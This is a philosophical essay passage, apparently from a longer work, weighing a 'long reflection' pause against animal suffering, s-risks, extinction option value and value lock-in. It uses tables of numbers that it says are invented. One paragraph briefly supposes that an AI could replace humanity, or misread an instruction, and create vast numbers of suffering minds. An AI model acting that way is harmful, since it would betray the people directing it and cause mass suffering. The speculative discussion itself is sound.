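Far more animals live in the wild than on farms, though estimates of how many vary widely. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, by the researcher Brian Tomasik, puts wild land vertebrates at between 100 billion and 100 trillion, and fish at between 10 trillion and a quadrillion or more. Tomasik calls these his own amateur estimates. They are for animals alive at one time, so they should be compared with the 24 billion farmed animals alive at once, not with the number slaughtered each year. That range implies between four and four thousand wild land vertebrates for every farmed one.

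The number of tiny animals in the soil may be better known than the number of lizards and frogs. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. They estimated that the soil contains about 10¹⁹ arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites, and that the true figure is probably between half and twice as many. They warn that researchers have sampled mostly in rich countries and in seasons when the animals are plentiful. About 95 per cent of these arthropods are mites and springtails, and nobody knows whether a springtail can suffer. Someone who thinks it can't will leave nearly all of the 10¹⁹ out of a count of animals that can suffer, but if they are included, farmed animals hardly affect the total.

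People also disagree about whether wild animals' lives are bad on the whole. Many species have far more young than can survive. A female dust mite, for example, lays 60 to 100 eggs in her last five weeks, and if the population is stable, all but two of the young die before they reproduce. Tomasik thinks most animals probably experience more suffering than happiness, except perhaps those that live for more than about three years. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, argues that nobody can show this, because nobody knows how many hours of eating grass would make up for five minutes of being eaten alive.

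On the total view, the answer to that question determines whether nature is very bad or very good. It matters much less on the strictest suffering-focused view, which doesn't let one animal's happiness make up for another's agony. Someone who holds that view needs to know only that a great deal of severe suffering occurs, and the reply to Tomasik doesn't contradict that.

### Which losses count as irreversible

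One objection to the long reflection is that it protects options but ignores experiences, which are also irreversible. Its defenders worry that hasty settlers might permanently close off possible futures, but a pig's pain can't be undone either. MacAskill's remark that 10,000 years amount to nothing leaves out that pain, unless people have already ended such suffering, as he sometimes imagines.

The word "irreversible" allows this because it has several senses. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic ones, and asks whether each purely describes the world or partly evaluates it. If a hen's legs are too damaged to heal, a vet would call the injury irreversible. But the injury, like the death in the clinic without power, removes none of humanity's options.

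That suggests a principled difference between settling space and farming animals. A bad settlement could limit what people can do for billions of years, while a bad year on farms affects only that year and does not limit what they can do later. This is a good reason to be more careful about launching settlers than about most other decisions.

However, it doesn't justify leaving the bad year out. Imagine two worlds that reach 2130 with the same technology, population and empty galaxies. People closed the factory farms in 2030 in the first world and in 2129 in the second. Both worlds have the same options, yet almost anyone who cares about animals will think the first has gone better. Options matter because of the lives people can bring about or prevent by using them. If those future lives count, so do the lives of animals during the pause. The difference is therefore one of size, and the suffering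 belongs in the comparison as a delay loss, alongside the lost galaxies and the human deaths.

The size of that loss depends on whether later happiness can make up for it. On the total view it can, in the sense that a sufficiently happy future would leave total wellbeing as high as if the animals had never suffered. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, asks whether anything can outweigh or compensate for extreme suffering, and thinks astonishingly few people consider the question seriously. Someone who answers no will regard a century of factory farming as damage that no future can repair. So a planner who calls only lost options irreversible, and treats everything else as a temporary inconvenience, has taken a side on a disputed moral question. She can restore neutrality of justification by counting the suffering separately, at whatever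 weight each view gives it.

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying extra to "freeze the status quo" while new information arrives. Freezing the status quo in a canyon preserves a river and some fish, but freezing it for the whole world would also keep animal farming going.

### Ending farming during the pause

Defenders can reply that the plan does not require anyone to keep the farms. It defers only irreversible choices, and ending animal farming is reversible, since people who changed their minds could breed chickens again. Ord wants people to end the injustices of the meat industry and those that animals suffer in the wild. If people closed the farms in the first years of the pause, the trillions in the table would fall to a small fraction of that number.

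This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the plan forbids abolition, but permission to end animal farming is no reason to expect that people will end it. The number of animals slaughtered is still rising, and people eat more chicken per head than they used to. *How much current animal suffering does longtermism let us ignore?*, a forum post, suggests that most people accept factory farming because they grew up with it and like cheap meat. It also suggests that the usual excuses would be much less convincing if the industry did not exist and somebody proposed to create it. A pause would not change people's upbringing or their liking for cheap meat. A plan could instead require the relief of suffering as a condition of the pause, rather than only permit it.

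The reply works much less well for wild animals. Suppose scientists could alter a species of frog so that each female laid five eggs instead of thousands, and far fewer tadpoles starved. Once the altered frogs had bred across a continent, nobody could reverse the change, and the birds and fish that live on tadpoles might have died out. Removing predators or redesigning ecosystems would be at least as hard to undo. These choices are irreversible by the plan's standard, so the pause would defer them. People could still vaccinate a herd or rescue animals from a flood, because they can stop at any time, but these measures would reach only a tiny share of wild animals.

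So the first reply covers farmed animals but leaves out most wild ones. By Tomasik's estimates, farmed animals are at most about a fifth of all living land vertebrates, and possibly less than one in 4,000. The pause would therefore allow the remedy for farmed animals but delay the most ambitious remedies for the larger number in the wild. Farmed animals may suffer more on average, so their share of the suffering could be greater than their share of the population.

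There is a good case for waiting before altering ecosystems. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves begin with the argument that if suffering is bad, people have some duty to reduce it in nature, though other values such as biodiversity may compete with that duty. They doubt that people can solve the problem. According to the reply to Tomasik, some targeted measures may reduce suffering, but destroying habitats is unlikely to be justified. Altering frogs today might cause a plague of the insects they eat, with more suffering than before. Ecologists could learn a great deal about such effects in a century, partly from trials on a fenced island. Someone with a suffering-focused view may herself want to wait for that knowledge, in which case she loses little from the pause until it arrives. The pause begins to disadvantage her when ecologists know enough to act but everyone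 else is still debating what is valuable.

### The break-even reduction in s-risk

A second reply weighs the suffering that will continue during a pause against the suffering the pause might prevent. *For A Deep Reflection* warns that a civilisation expanding today might take factory farming and wild animal suffering with it. If reflection makes such an s-risk even slightly less likely, the expected suffering this prevents could exceed everything animals endure while people deliberate.

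Call all the suffering on Earth in one year, at today's level, an Earth-year. A century's pause then costs at most 100 Earth-years. If an s-risk would cause N times Earth's present suffering for T years, and the pause lowers its probability by d, the pause reduces suffering overall when

d × N × T > 100

The break-even reduction is therefore 100/(N × T). With this unit, nobody has to decide first how many frogs or springtails count. If the future worlds contain the same mix of creatures as Earth, the doubtful numbers appear on both sides and cancel. The sizes in the next table are invented for illustration.

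| What the s-risk would involve | Size in Earth-years | Break-even for a century's pause | Break-even for a 10,000-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth as it is now for 10,000 more years | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | certain prevention |
| 1,000 planets like Earth for a million years | 10⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| A million planets like Earth for a million years | 10¹² | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

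In the second row, a pause that lowered the probability of the s-risk from 5 per cent to 4.99999 per cent would break even. If AI shortened the deliberation to five years, a reduction of one in 200 million would be enough. At the current rate, about 440 billion land animals would still be slaughtered in those five years.

These thresholds are so low that the length of the pause hardly matters compared with whether the pause lowers or raises the s-risk. Length also hardly mattered on the total view, where the loss was galaxies. The formula applies to increases in risk as well as reductions. In the second row, a pause that raised the probability of the s-risk by one in 100,000 would be a hundred times worse than the century of suffering itself.

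There are serious reasons to think that a long reflection might increase expected suffering. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, finds it hard to believe that people could eliminate all existential risks without considerably raising s-risks, or at least changing them unpredictably. Vinding adds that malevolent people might take over the deliberation, or that bad values might win because it was poorly organised. Even a plan that works as intended can increase expected suffering, because it makes a populated future more likely. Suppose that putting safety first raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, and that one surviving future in a hundred contains the s-risk. The added chance of survival then raises the probability of the s-risk by one in 10,000, and reflection would have to lower it by more than that to leave people with suffering-focused views better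 off.

The second reply therefore shows that present suffering need not outweigh the benefits of waiting, but it doesn't establish that those benefits exist. That would require evidence that a reflecting civilisation would be less likely to cause suffering on a huge scale, and it is unclear what that evidence could be before anyone has tried such reflection.

### Why suffering-focused thinkers disagree

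People who want above all to minimise suffering, and who add it up across all times and places, have no reason in principle to reject this kind of calculation. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk), Tomasik calls the suffering now occurring in nature tragic, but says it "pales by comparison" with the good or harm that our descendants could do. He worries that they might make other planets habitable, deliberately spread life through space or simulate sentient beings. His first priority is to make sure that future intelligence prevents the suffering of wild animals instead of multiplying it. Someone who reasons like this should accept a century of suffering in exchange for a real reduction in those dangers, though Tomasik isn't discussing the long reflection there.

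Others distrust arguments in which a tiny probability of something enormous outweighs a certain harm. Nobody can measure a change of one in ten billion in the chance of a catastrophe thousands of years away, or even tell whether the chance rises or falls. Vinding explores what follows if people are clueless about the long-term effects of everything they do, although he isn't convinced that they are. He imagines someone who is 95 per cent confident in the view that all consequences matter, and 5 per cent confident in the view that only consequences people can realistically estimate matter. If the first view gives her no guidance because nobody can tell which choice is better in the long run, she should follow the second. In one of his toy models, 99 per cent of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years.

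A limit like that greatly changes the result. If we treat the 700 years as a cut-off, for simplicity, and the worst that could follow a century's pause is 600 years at ten times today's suffering, that outcome amounts to 6,000 Earth-years. The pause would then have to lower the probability of that outcome by about 1.7 percentage points to break even.

But a low break-even point doesn't mean that the actual effect is tiny. A defender might believe that careful deliberation would cut the chance of an s-risk from 5 per cent to 4, which are ordinary probabilities. Someone who distrusts arguments based on tiny probabilities could accept this one if the defender had good grounds for the estimate. The distrust is an objection to people who admit they have no such grounds but argue that the stakes are so large that any chance is enough.

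Another objection is that people owe something to the animals they are harming now. A company that poisons a village's well has to stop, even if it could save more lives by spending the money elsewhere. Similarly, someone might think that people who run factory farms or buy from them have a duty to stop, and that benefits to creatures in the distant future don't cancel it. This objection is most convincing for farmed animals, because people cause their suffering directly, but people could help those animals during the pause without breaking its rules. The pause would hinder efforts to help wild animals, but the duty to them is weaker, or at least more disputed, because nobody causes most of their suffering. The duty to animals being harmed now is therefore a strong reason to insist on closing the farms, but a weaker reason to reject the pause.

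Vinding, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, adds a reason that does not depend on rights or forecasts. He describes a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale and who can stop them immediately. The general's other moral beliefs give no answer because the long-term consequences are too uncertain. Vinding says a compassionate person would end the torture anyway, and he considers passivity in the face of suffering a serious vice. Numbers also matter on this approach. It is more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10, whatever the effects centuries later.

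Vinding was writing about uncertainty, not the long reflection, but his argument applies there too. By his reasoning, a society that debated the meaning of life for a century while its slaughterhouses kept running would be deliberating when it should be acting, and it could avoid this objection by closing them first. His approach doesn't rule out waiting, however, because he offers it partly as a fallback for cases where other views give no guidance. Someone with solid evidence that a pause would prevent far worse suffering is not in that position.

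In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding raises the practical worry that work on the far future can turn into a game of "speculative abstractions" with little connection to real suffering. He suggests that helping nearby creatures, even insects, guards against this. This claim about human psychology is plausible for a century in which deliberation is everyone's main occupation. People who stopped responding to the animals in front of them might also become worse at judging how much animals' suffering matters.

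### Time-sensitive work against the worst outcomes

A pause could be desirable but still be the wrong thing to work for. Vinding points out that resources used to try to secure a long reflection can't go to problems that may be more important and more urgent, such as avoiding worst-case outcomes. He considers the reflection very unlikely. It would need strong limits on what people may do, and he suspects that the idea of choosing this for all of humanity rests on an illusion of control.

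Suppose a campaign for a worldwide pause has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, and that the pause would make an s-risk one percentage point less likely. On average, the campaign then lowers the probability of the s-risk by one in 100,000. If the same people and money could lower it by one in 10,000 through direct work, the direct work is ten times as effective, and the campaign would need a 1 per cent chance of success to match it. These figures are invented, but they show that someone can value reflection highly and still raise the objection if they think a pause is unlikely enough to be achieved.

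Timing makes the objection stronger. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, thinks people are plausibly in a better position now than later to reduce the most pressing risks of this kind, partly because "later" may be too late. If a cruel regime becomes permanent in 2050, a reflection planned for 2100 will not change it. This problem is separate from the doubt about whether later generations would act on suffering-focused conclusions if they reached them.

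The two kinds of work partly overlap. MacAskill and Ord want humanity to become safe before it reflects, and preventing a permanent tyranny would serve that aim and also reduce s-risks. But other parts of their first step, such as protecting humanity from an asteroid, do little to reduce s-risks and may even increase them by making a large future more likely. Someone with a suffering-focused view could therefore support part of the preparation for a long reflection and oppose spending on the rest.

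Vinding's essay argues that altruists reflect too little, and he recommends that each of them spend at least a year of a forty-year career on questions of value before settling on a cause. Because a long reflection is so unlikely, he thinks there is no substitute for reflecting now. Nobody else has to pause what they are doing, so animals lose only the help that these altruists would otherwise have given in that time.

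## Leaving later generations to decide whether civilisation should expand or end

An altruist who spends a year on questions of value may still not know whether humanity's future will be good. Some philosophers think she should want humanity to survive anyway, because later generations will know more than she does and can still end civilisation if it turns out to do more harm than good. If this option value argument works, even someone with a suffering-focused view has a strong reason to protect humanity from extinction and let later generations decide whether civilisation should continue.

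Doubts about the future extend beyond people who give suffering priority. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking the future worthwhile but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. Todd May argues that people torment so many animals that we should seriously consider whether human extinction would be desirable.

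### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the fact that extinction is final. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, adds that another intelligent species might evolve in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will stay habitable. But nobody could make that happen after learning that extinction had been a mistake.

Survival, by contrast, seems to leave every choice open, including the choice to end civilisation. In his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), MacAskill wrote that people who continue to exist can always let themselves go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly reduce their numbers. Our descendants will also have had more time to study ethics and the universe. So if we are deeply unsure what to aim for, we should keep the choice open for them. Bostrom drew this conclusion in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global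 Priority* (2013), where he saw "great option value" in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

The argument for letting later generations decide is like the one for quasi-option value, with extinction in place of the dam. In its simplest form, it makes a person's present moral views almost irrelevant. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that creating happy lives cannot make up for suffering. If she is right, her descendants will find out and choose not to expand into space, so she loses little by letting them decide. If she is wrong, they will fill the galaxies with happy people. Lukas Gloor reports in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) that some people think a credence between 1 and 20 per cent in views that value such a future is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

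### Who would use the option

Gloor thinks people give far too much weight to the argument that we should prevent extinction now and leave moral philosophy to later generations, who will reduce suffering if they decide that it matters most. In Gloor's view, if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds control the future, they will already have prevented most of the worst outcomes. Gloor is more worried that events will pass a point of no return and that compassionate people will never get control.

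Oswald-Drummond (2023) makes the same objection in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*. The inhabitants of a terrible world are very unlikely to reflect carefully and agree to end it. If they were able and willing to do that, it is hard to see how their world would have become so terrible.

Rozendal sorts possible descendants by whether they could change humanity's course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. Leaving the decision to them has value only if they are both able and willing. He allows for a few cases in which such people would still have good reason to choose extinction, but only if they could not improve the future in any other way. Leaving the option open can also do harm, since a small group might end a civilisation that was going very well.

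Deciding not to settle space is a more plausible use of the option than ending civilisation, which is an extreme choice. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), deciding against settlement would require our descendants to have good enough values, a good enough understanding of what settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness and coordination to act on their conclusions. They might have to resist strong economic pressure to expand, and they would have to stop every group that wanted to leave. A little progress on each condition would not be enough. If they had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the three conditions, they would have only about a 50 per cent chance of meeting them all.

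The victims of a bad future are also unlikely to be the ones making the choice. *The expected value of the long term future* notes that "not everyone enjoys option value". A hen on a factory farm has no say in whether the farm stays open, and the same could be true of any powerless beings that our descendants create for their own use.

### Three futures

Some invented numbers illustrate how much difference the objection makes. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future has a 50 per cent chance of being run by wise and kind people, a 45 per cent chance of being run by indifferent people, and a 5 per cent chance of being run by malicious people. Extinction counts as zero. The table shows the value of expanding into space in each case, on a suffering-focused view and on a balanced view that also values happy lives.

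| View | Wise (50%) | Indifferent (45%) | Malicious (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −10 | −100 | −1,000 | −100 |
| Balanced | +400 | 0 | −1,000 | +150 |

These averages leave out the option of not expanding. Suppose that wise people would discover which view is right and act on it. If the suffering-focused view is right, they would not expand, and their −10 would become 0. Indifferent and malicious people would expand anyway. The average on the suffering-focused view would rise from −100 to −95, so the option is worth 5, or a twentieth of the expected harm.

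Suppose someone is unsure which view is right and, for simplicity, measures both on the same scale. Without the option, she should want humanity to survive if she gives the balanced view a probability above 40 per cent. With the option, the threshold falls only to about 39 per cent. If wise people were certain to run the future, any probability above zero would be enough, which is the simple argument's conclusion. But if she gives the balanced view only 1 per cent, she should want humanity to survive only if wise people have at least about a 98 per cent chance of being in charge, assuming indifferent people remain nine times as likely as malicious ones otherwise. The simple argument therefore depends on great confidence that wise people will be in charge.

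Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the option. When they gave the value of the future a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth 0.07. They call this value "fairly moderate" and say it depends heavily on a person's moral and factual beliefs. The option is worth more to someone who trusts later generations but doesn't know which moral view is right, because those generations may work it out, and nothing to someone whose only doubt is whether later generations will be altruistic at all.

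The table also treats each future as having a single kind of ruler. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves. Wise people could then leave their own share of the galaxies empty, but indifferent people might still settle the rest.

### What Gloor would do instead

Gloor instead proposes working directly to make the worst futures less likely. As with the break-even figures for a century's pause, even a small cut in the chance of suffering on a cosmic scale can matter more than ending all the suffering on Earth. He doubts that preventing extinction serves this aim. Some s-risks involve people creating suffering, and others involve people failing to relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Since the universe looks empty, he thinks people are more likely to create suffering than to find it. By suffering-focused standards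 alone, the risks of humanity's expansion then seem to outweigh its possible benefits.

But Gloor doesn't think that preventing catastrophes necessarily makes suffering more likely. He estimates that a large pandemic or nuclear war would have an 80 to 93 per cent chance of only delaying space settlement, because survivors would probably rebuild. Their civilisation might have worse values and more conflict, so preventing the catastrophe could also prevent suffering. He tentatively thinks this benefit is smaller than the harm from making expansion more likely, but says new insights could change his mind.

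Artificial intelligence is different because AI systems that replaced humanity might settle space themselves, and could create vast numbers of suffering minds because those minds were useful. Gloor therefore thinks that alignment, which means giving AI systems the aims people want them to have, is probably good on suffering-focused views as well as others. His main reservation is that an AI with almost the right aims might sometimes cause more suffering than one with unrelated aims. For example, a system that misinterpreted an instruction to create as many happy minds as possible might create huge numbers of minds that suffer.

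Gloor also grants that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". Some risk of suffering would remain after a long reflection, and careful people could still reduce it. They might also learn something that changes the comparison, such as that failing to relieve suffering elsewhere is a bigger danger than it now appears. And if many people come to value creating happy lives after reflecting, they will probably create more of them, so the future will be better on that view than it looked beforehand. Gloor considers option value highly relevant for someone who already gives substantial probability to views that value creating happy lives.

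### If wise people disagree

The wise people in the table always discover the right view. A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post doubts that reflective humans would be so reliable, and says that many people have "horrifying values". Such people might accept enormous s-risks in exchange for enormous benefits, punish outsiders and dissenters severely, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. The commenter compares them to machines whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and which pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

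The same commenter points out that the option value argument works best when a person keeps her own options open. Even then, she might become selfish or lose her ideals before she chooses. If she leaves the choice to humanity, she also faces the risk that other people never shared those ideals.

This matters most on strict suffering-focused views. Gloor counts a vast civilisation as an s-risk even if 99 per cent of its members are very well off, if the other 1 per cent suffer greatly. Wise people with a balanced view might be proud of such a civilisation. Suppose their expansion is worth −100 on the suffering-focused view instead of −10. The average without the option is then −145, and the option is worth 50 if wise people would always stay at home, but only 5 if they would do so one time in ten. So the critics may underestimate the option's value for someone with a strict view, but only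 if she can expect later generations to agree with her.

One critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz argues that many longtermists, people who give priority to improving the distant future, may on reflection endorse suffering-focused views. The argument relies on a problem for the total view that philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, suppose one world contains a million people with wonderful lives, each worth +100, and no suffering. A second world contains ten million people whose lives are pure suffering, each worth −100, and 1.2 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, each worth +1. The first world has a total of 100 million. The second has −1,000 million plus 1,200 million, or 200 million, so the total view ranks it higher.

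Giving suffering ten times the weight doesn't remove the problem, because 10.2 billion barely good lives would again bring the total to 200 million. The critic therefore favours views on which no number of slightly good lives can outweigh extreme suffering. People who find the Very Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable may move towards such views as they reflect further. The critic adds that evolution probably biased people towards believing that life is worth the suffering, since a species that believed otherwise would leave fewer descendants.

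But the critic accepts that every theory in this area has implications that are very hard to believe, and concludes that people should be highly uncertain. Opponents can reply that people reject the world with the larger total because they can't imagine how much good billions of small benefits would add up to. Gloor, who argues from a suffering-focused position, has the impression that more people come to value a large, happy future, or at least strongly oppose extinction, after working through the arguments. None of this is good evidence of what people would think after centuries of discussion.

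Even if reflection does favour suffering-focused views, that creates a problem for the option value argument. If the chance of the suffering-focused view being right rose from 30 to 60 per cent in the original table, wise people would be twice as likely to use the option, and its expected value would rise from 1.5 to 3. But the expected value of survival, including the option, would fall from 76.5 to 3, which would nearly remove the reason to want humanity to survive.

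### Why the critics oppose raising extinction risk

None of these critics concludes that anyone should make extinction more likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that efforts to prevent it do good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their outcomes. They expect later generations to want things that we would value, or things that we would not care about, much more often than the exact opposite of what we value. People who want good things would pursue them deliberately, whereas people indifferent to them would mostly cause harm as a side effect. The balanced view in the table can therefore favour survival even without option value.

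Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give people with suffering-focused views reasons to reconsider whether human extinction would reduce suffering. If humanity disappeared, another species, extraterrestrials or an AI might settle space instead, and might care less about suffering than people do. Wild animals would also go on suffering on Earth. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, argues that only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelties of nature.

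Other reasons do not depend on such forecasts. Gloor thinks morality requires respect for other people's life goals as well as compassion, and most people want humanity to continue. He says people with suffering-focused views should not increase extinction risks and should look for more cooperative ways to prevent suffering. If a future would be wonderful for most people but terrible for some, nearly everyone would support helping those who suffer, but very few would support preventing that future altogether.

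Deliberately raising the risk would probably also increase suffering. It could cause a catastrophe that humanity survives but that leaves the world poorer and more violent. It would also discredit the cause of reducing suffering. Anyone who thought it justified should take seriously that her moral view or her forecast might be wrong. Oswald-Drummond recommends spending some effort on improving the future in case humanity survives, which people with almost any moral view could welcome.

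### Preventing extinction and delaying settlement

The objection is much weaker against the case for delaying space settlement. Preventing extinction makes all three futures in the table more likely, including those run by indifferent and malicious people. Delaying settlement doesn't add those futures if the civilisation will survive anyway, because they were already possible.

By suffering-focused standards, lowering the risk of extinction by ten percentage points changes the expected outcome by −10 if settlement is inevitable, and by −9.5 if wise people can still refuse it. The option to refuse makes the loss slightly smaller. But if humanity is going to survive, delaying settlement to give wise people that same option improves the expected outcome from −100 to −95, a gain of 5 before subtracting the suffering during the wait.

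The delay also keeps the choice open. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on s-risks whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, warns that if people settle space before reflecting enough together, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to cooperate on preventing suffering. Survival alone would not keep the choice open then, because a surviving civilisation could lose the ability to stop its own expansion.

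A pause might also change who runs the future. In the original table, moving one percentage point of probability from indifferent people to wise ones improves the expected outcome by 1 on the suffering-focused view, if the wise people then stay at home. But malicious people would do so much harm that moving half a percentage point from wise people to malicious ones would cancel the whole gain of 5. Someone with a suffering-focused view should therefore care more about who might take over during a pause than about how many new arguments the deliberators will hear.

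A defender of the objection could reply that only a fairly wise world would agree to a pause, so a pause too would happen where it is least needed. This is partly right, but agreeing to wait may take less virtue than giving up space permanently. Governments indifferent to suffering might still sign a treaty because each feared that a rival would claim the nearby stars first. The treaty could hold them back for a time, but if they were still indifferent when it ended, they would expand then.

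## Preventing irreversible change for centuries

A treaty between rivals who each fear losing a race to settle space might hold for a few decades, but a long reflection would have to last for centuries at least. In that time, the people who agreed to it would die and their successors would come to want other things. Somebody would have to enforce it, and how they did so would suit some people's values better than others.

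### Changes that nobody chooses

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the proposal in 2021. He starts from the claim that people in similar circumstances make similar small choices, which within a few decades can add up to a change that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. For example, parents on an island might start speaking the mainland's language to their children to help them find work later. Any family could switch back the next day, but after three generations the island's own language could have no speakers left, even though nobody decided to give it up.

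Hanson thinks irreversible changes are very common. Preventing all of them would require supervising ordinary life everywhere, rather than just controlling a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Ord guessed in *The Precipice* that humanity could become safe with a bare minimum of binding international rules, but Hanson thinks an authority that could stop all irreversible change would deserve to be called a world government.

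A pause lasting centuries would also change the people living under it. They would get used to a static world in which the main activity was discussing values, and many would come to think the world should be that way. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision to end it, and the pause might never end. Suppose twenty groups must all agree, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is about 12 per cent. If a few centuries of the pause lowered each group's chance to 80 per cent, the chance that all of them agree would fall to about 1 per cent.

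In a later essay, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson gives a reason to doubt that the pause would last for ever. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and the values behind a worldwide pause might change too. However, firms and nations have rivals, and MacAskill thinks a single global value system would face much less pressure to change. Dai has the opposite worry, that people will become overconfident and stop reflecting too early. A rule that makes the pause hard to end guards against this, but it also makes the pause more likely to last for ever.

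### The people who live through it

Stocker objects on behalf of the people who would have to do the waiting. MacAskill's 10,000 years would take about 500 generations. Philosophers might enjoy them, but other people would give up things they wanted, such as new technologies, for the sake of descendants more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Stocker quotes Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, who asked whether the living should be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". (Caryatids are statues that serve as columns.)

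The strength of this objection depends on how much people give up. If they live in the plenty that MacAskill imagines, they may lose very little. They would give up much more under a strict pause. Stocker suggests that people might accept the wait if they lived long enough to see it end, but extending lives that far is one of the choices they would have to reflect on first.

Some people would also be tempted to break the pause, because the first to explore the galaxy might gain a great deal. The more likely a violation seems, the less anyone gains by waiting, which tempts others to break the pause too. Stocker concludes that everyone would know the pause could not last, but this is too strong. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that governments have good reasons to keep cooperating when they can detect and respond to each other's violations.

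But nobody can call back a fleet that has left, so even rare violations matter. Suppose ten groups could each launch a fleet, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The pause then has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, each group's yearly chance of launching would have to be about one in a million.

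Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could prevent irreversible change so reliably, and that creating them is the kind of decision people should reflect on first. The same problem arises earlier, while humanity is still trying to become safe. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Ord admitted to Dai that removing every danger first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification. He expects most of the remaining traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

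### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill calls this difficulty with his proposal the "lock-in paradox". To prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, a society has to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as protection for certain kinds of free speech. He also suggests that international law might stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law restrains monopolies.

He doesn't think doing without such controls would be safer. If nobody steered the process, he expects that the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others. They could do so without being right, just as an empire that keeps slaves can conquer a neighbour that has freed its slaves.

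Hanson replies that a power strong enough to limit competition between nations could cause lock-in sooner than competition would. He suspects that many people want such a power because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose an open contest. He admits that MacAskill is less sure of today's values than these people are.

The tools for enforcing a pause make Hanson's worry more serious. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a small group might one day use surveillance and sophisticated lie detection to oppress everyone else permanently. An authority trying to enforce a strict pause would want the same technologies.

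The dangers of drift and of tyranny are both real, and nobody has good estimates of either. A weak authority may carry less total risk than a strict one or none. Suppose that without any control there is a 20 per cent chance that drift locks in bad values. A strict authority cuts this to 5 per cent but has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, for a total of 25 per cent. A weaker one cuts the risk from drift only to 12 per cent but has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, for a total of 14 per cent. On these invented figures the weaker authority is the safest option, although most of the risk from drift remains.

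### Thinking without growth or competition

Larks, whose essay describes the long reflection as a "great stagnation", is more worried about what a pause would do to people's thinking. Hunters with false beliefs about their prey go hungry, firms that misjudge their customers lose money, and war and trade have rewarded groups that understood the world. Without such pressures, ideas could still spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good or help to punish doubters. Larks thinks universities are more vulnerable to this than businesses, because academics depend on their colleagues' opinions while a firm can check its profits.

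In a society without growth, one group can gain only at another's expense. People would put their effort into politics instead of production, and use moral arguments to claim a larger share. Each group would start from the conclusion that it deserved more and then look for reasons. Larks calls the result moral propaganda. A ban on lying would not prevent it, since people can avoid awkward questions or repeat an analysis until they get the answer they want.

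This second argument applies only if the pause stops growth. Larks concedes that the proposal doesn't clearly do so, and examines a harsh version that later generations might adopt. MacAskill writes in his book that faster growth does not make a society morally superior, but that is no reason to prevent growth. Ord expects progress in most areas to continue. So the argument is a good warning about how people might carry out the plan, but a weak objection to the plan MacAskill and Ord describe.

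Staying in the solar system would eventually limit growth, but not for a long time. According to Forethought, the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. An economy that already used all the sunlight falling on Earth could therefore increase its energy use by 2 per cent a year for about 1,050 years before it needed another star. Even if settling the galaxy provided ten billion more suns, that growth could continue for only another 1,160 years or so, and ships would take thousands of years to reach them all.

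The argument about competition is harder to dismiss, because MacAskill does want to limit competition between countries. Larks points out that a cap on population could also spoil the evidence that MacAskill hopes to get from migration. If the most attractive country is full, nobody can move there, so migration no longer shows where people prefer to live.

Still, competition mainly tests beliefs about how the world works. Larks replies that engineering and trade teach habits of careful reasoning that people can then apply to ethics. This is plausible, though the slave-owning empire might have had excellent engineers. Ord and Dai, on the other side of the debate, are hopeful mainly because people have made moral progress over thousands of years. But those years were full of war, trade and political struggle, so they give little reason to expect the same progress in a world without rivalry.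 This supports Larks better than the argument about habits of reasoning does. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

### Banning only a few choices

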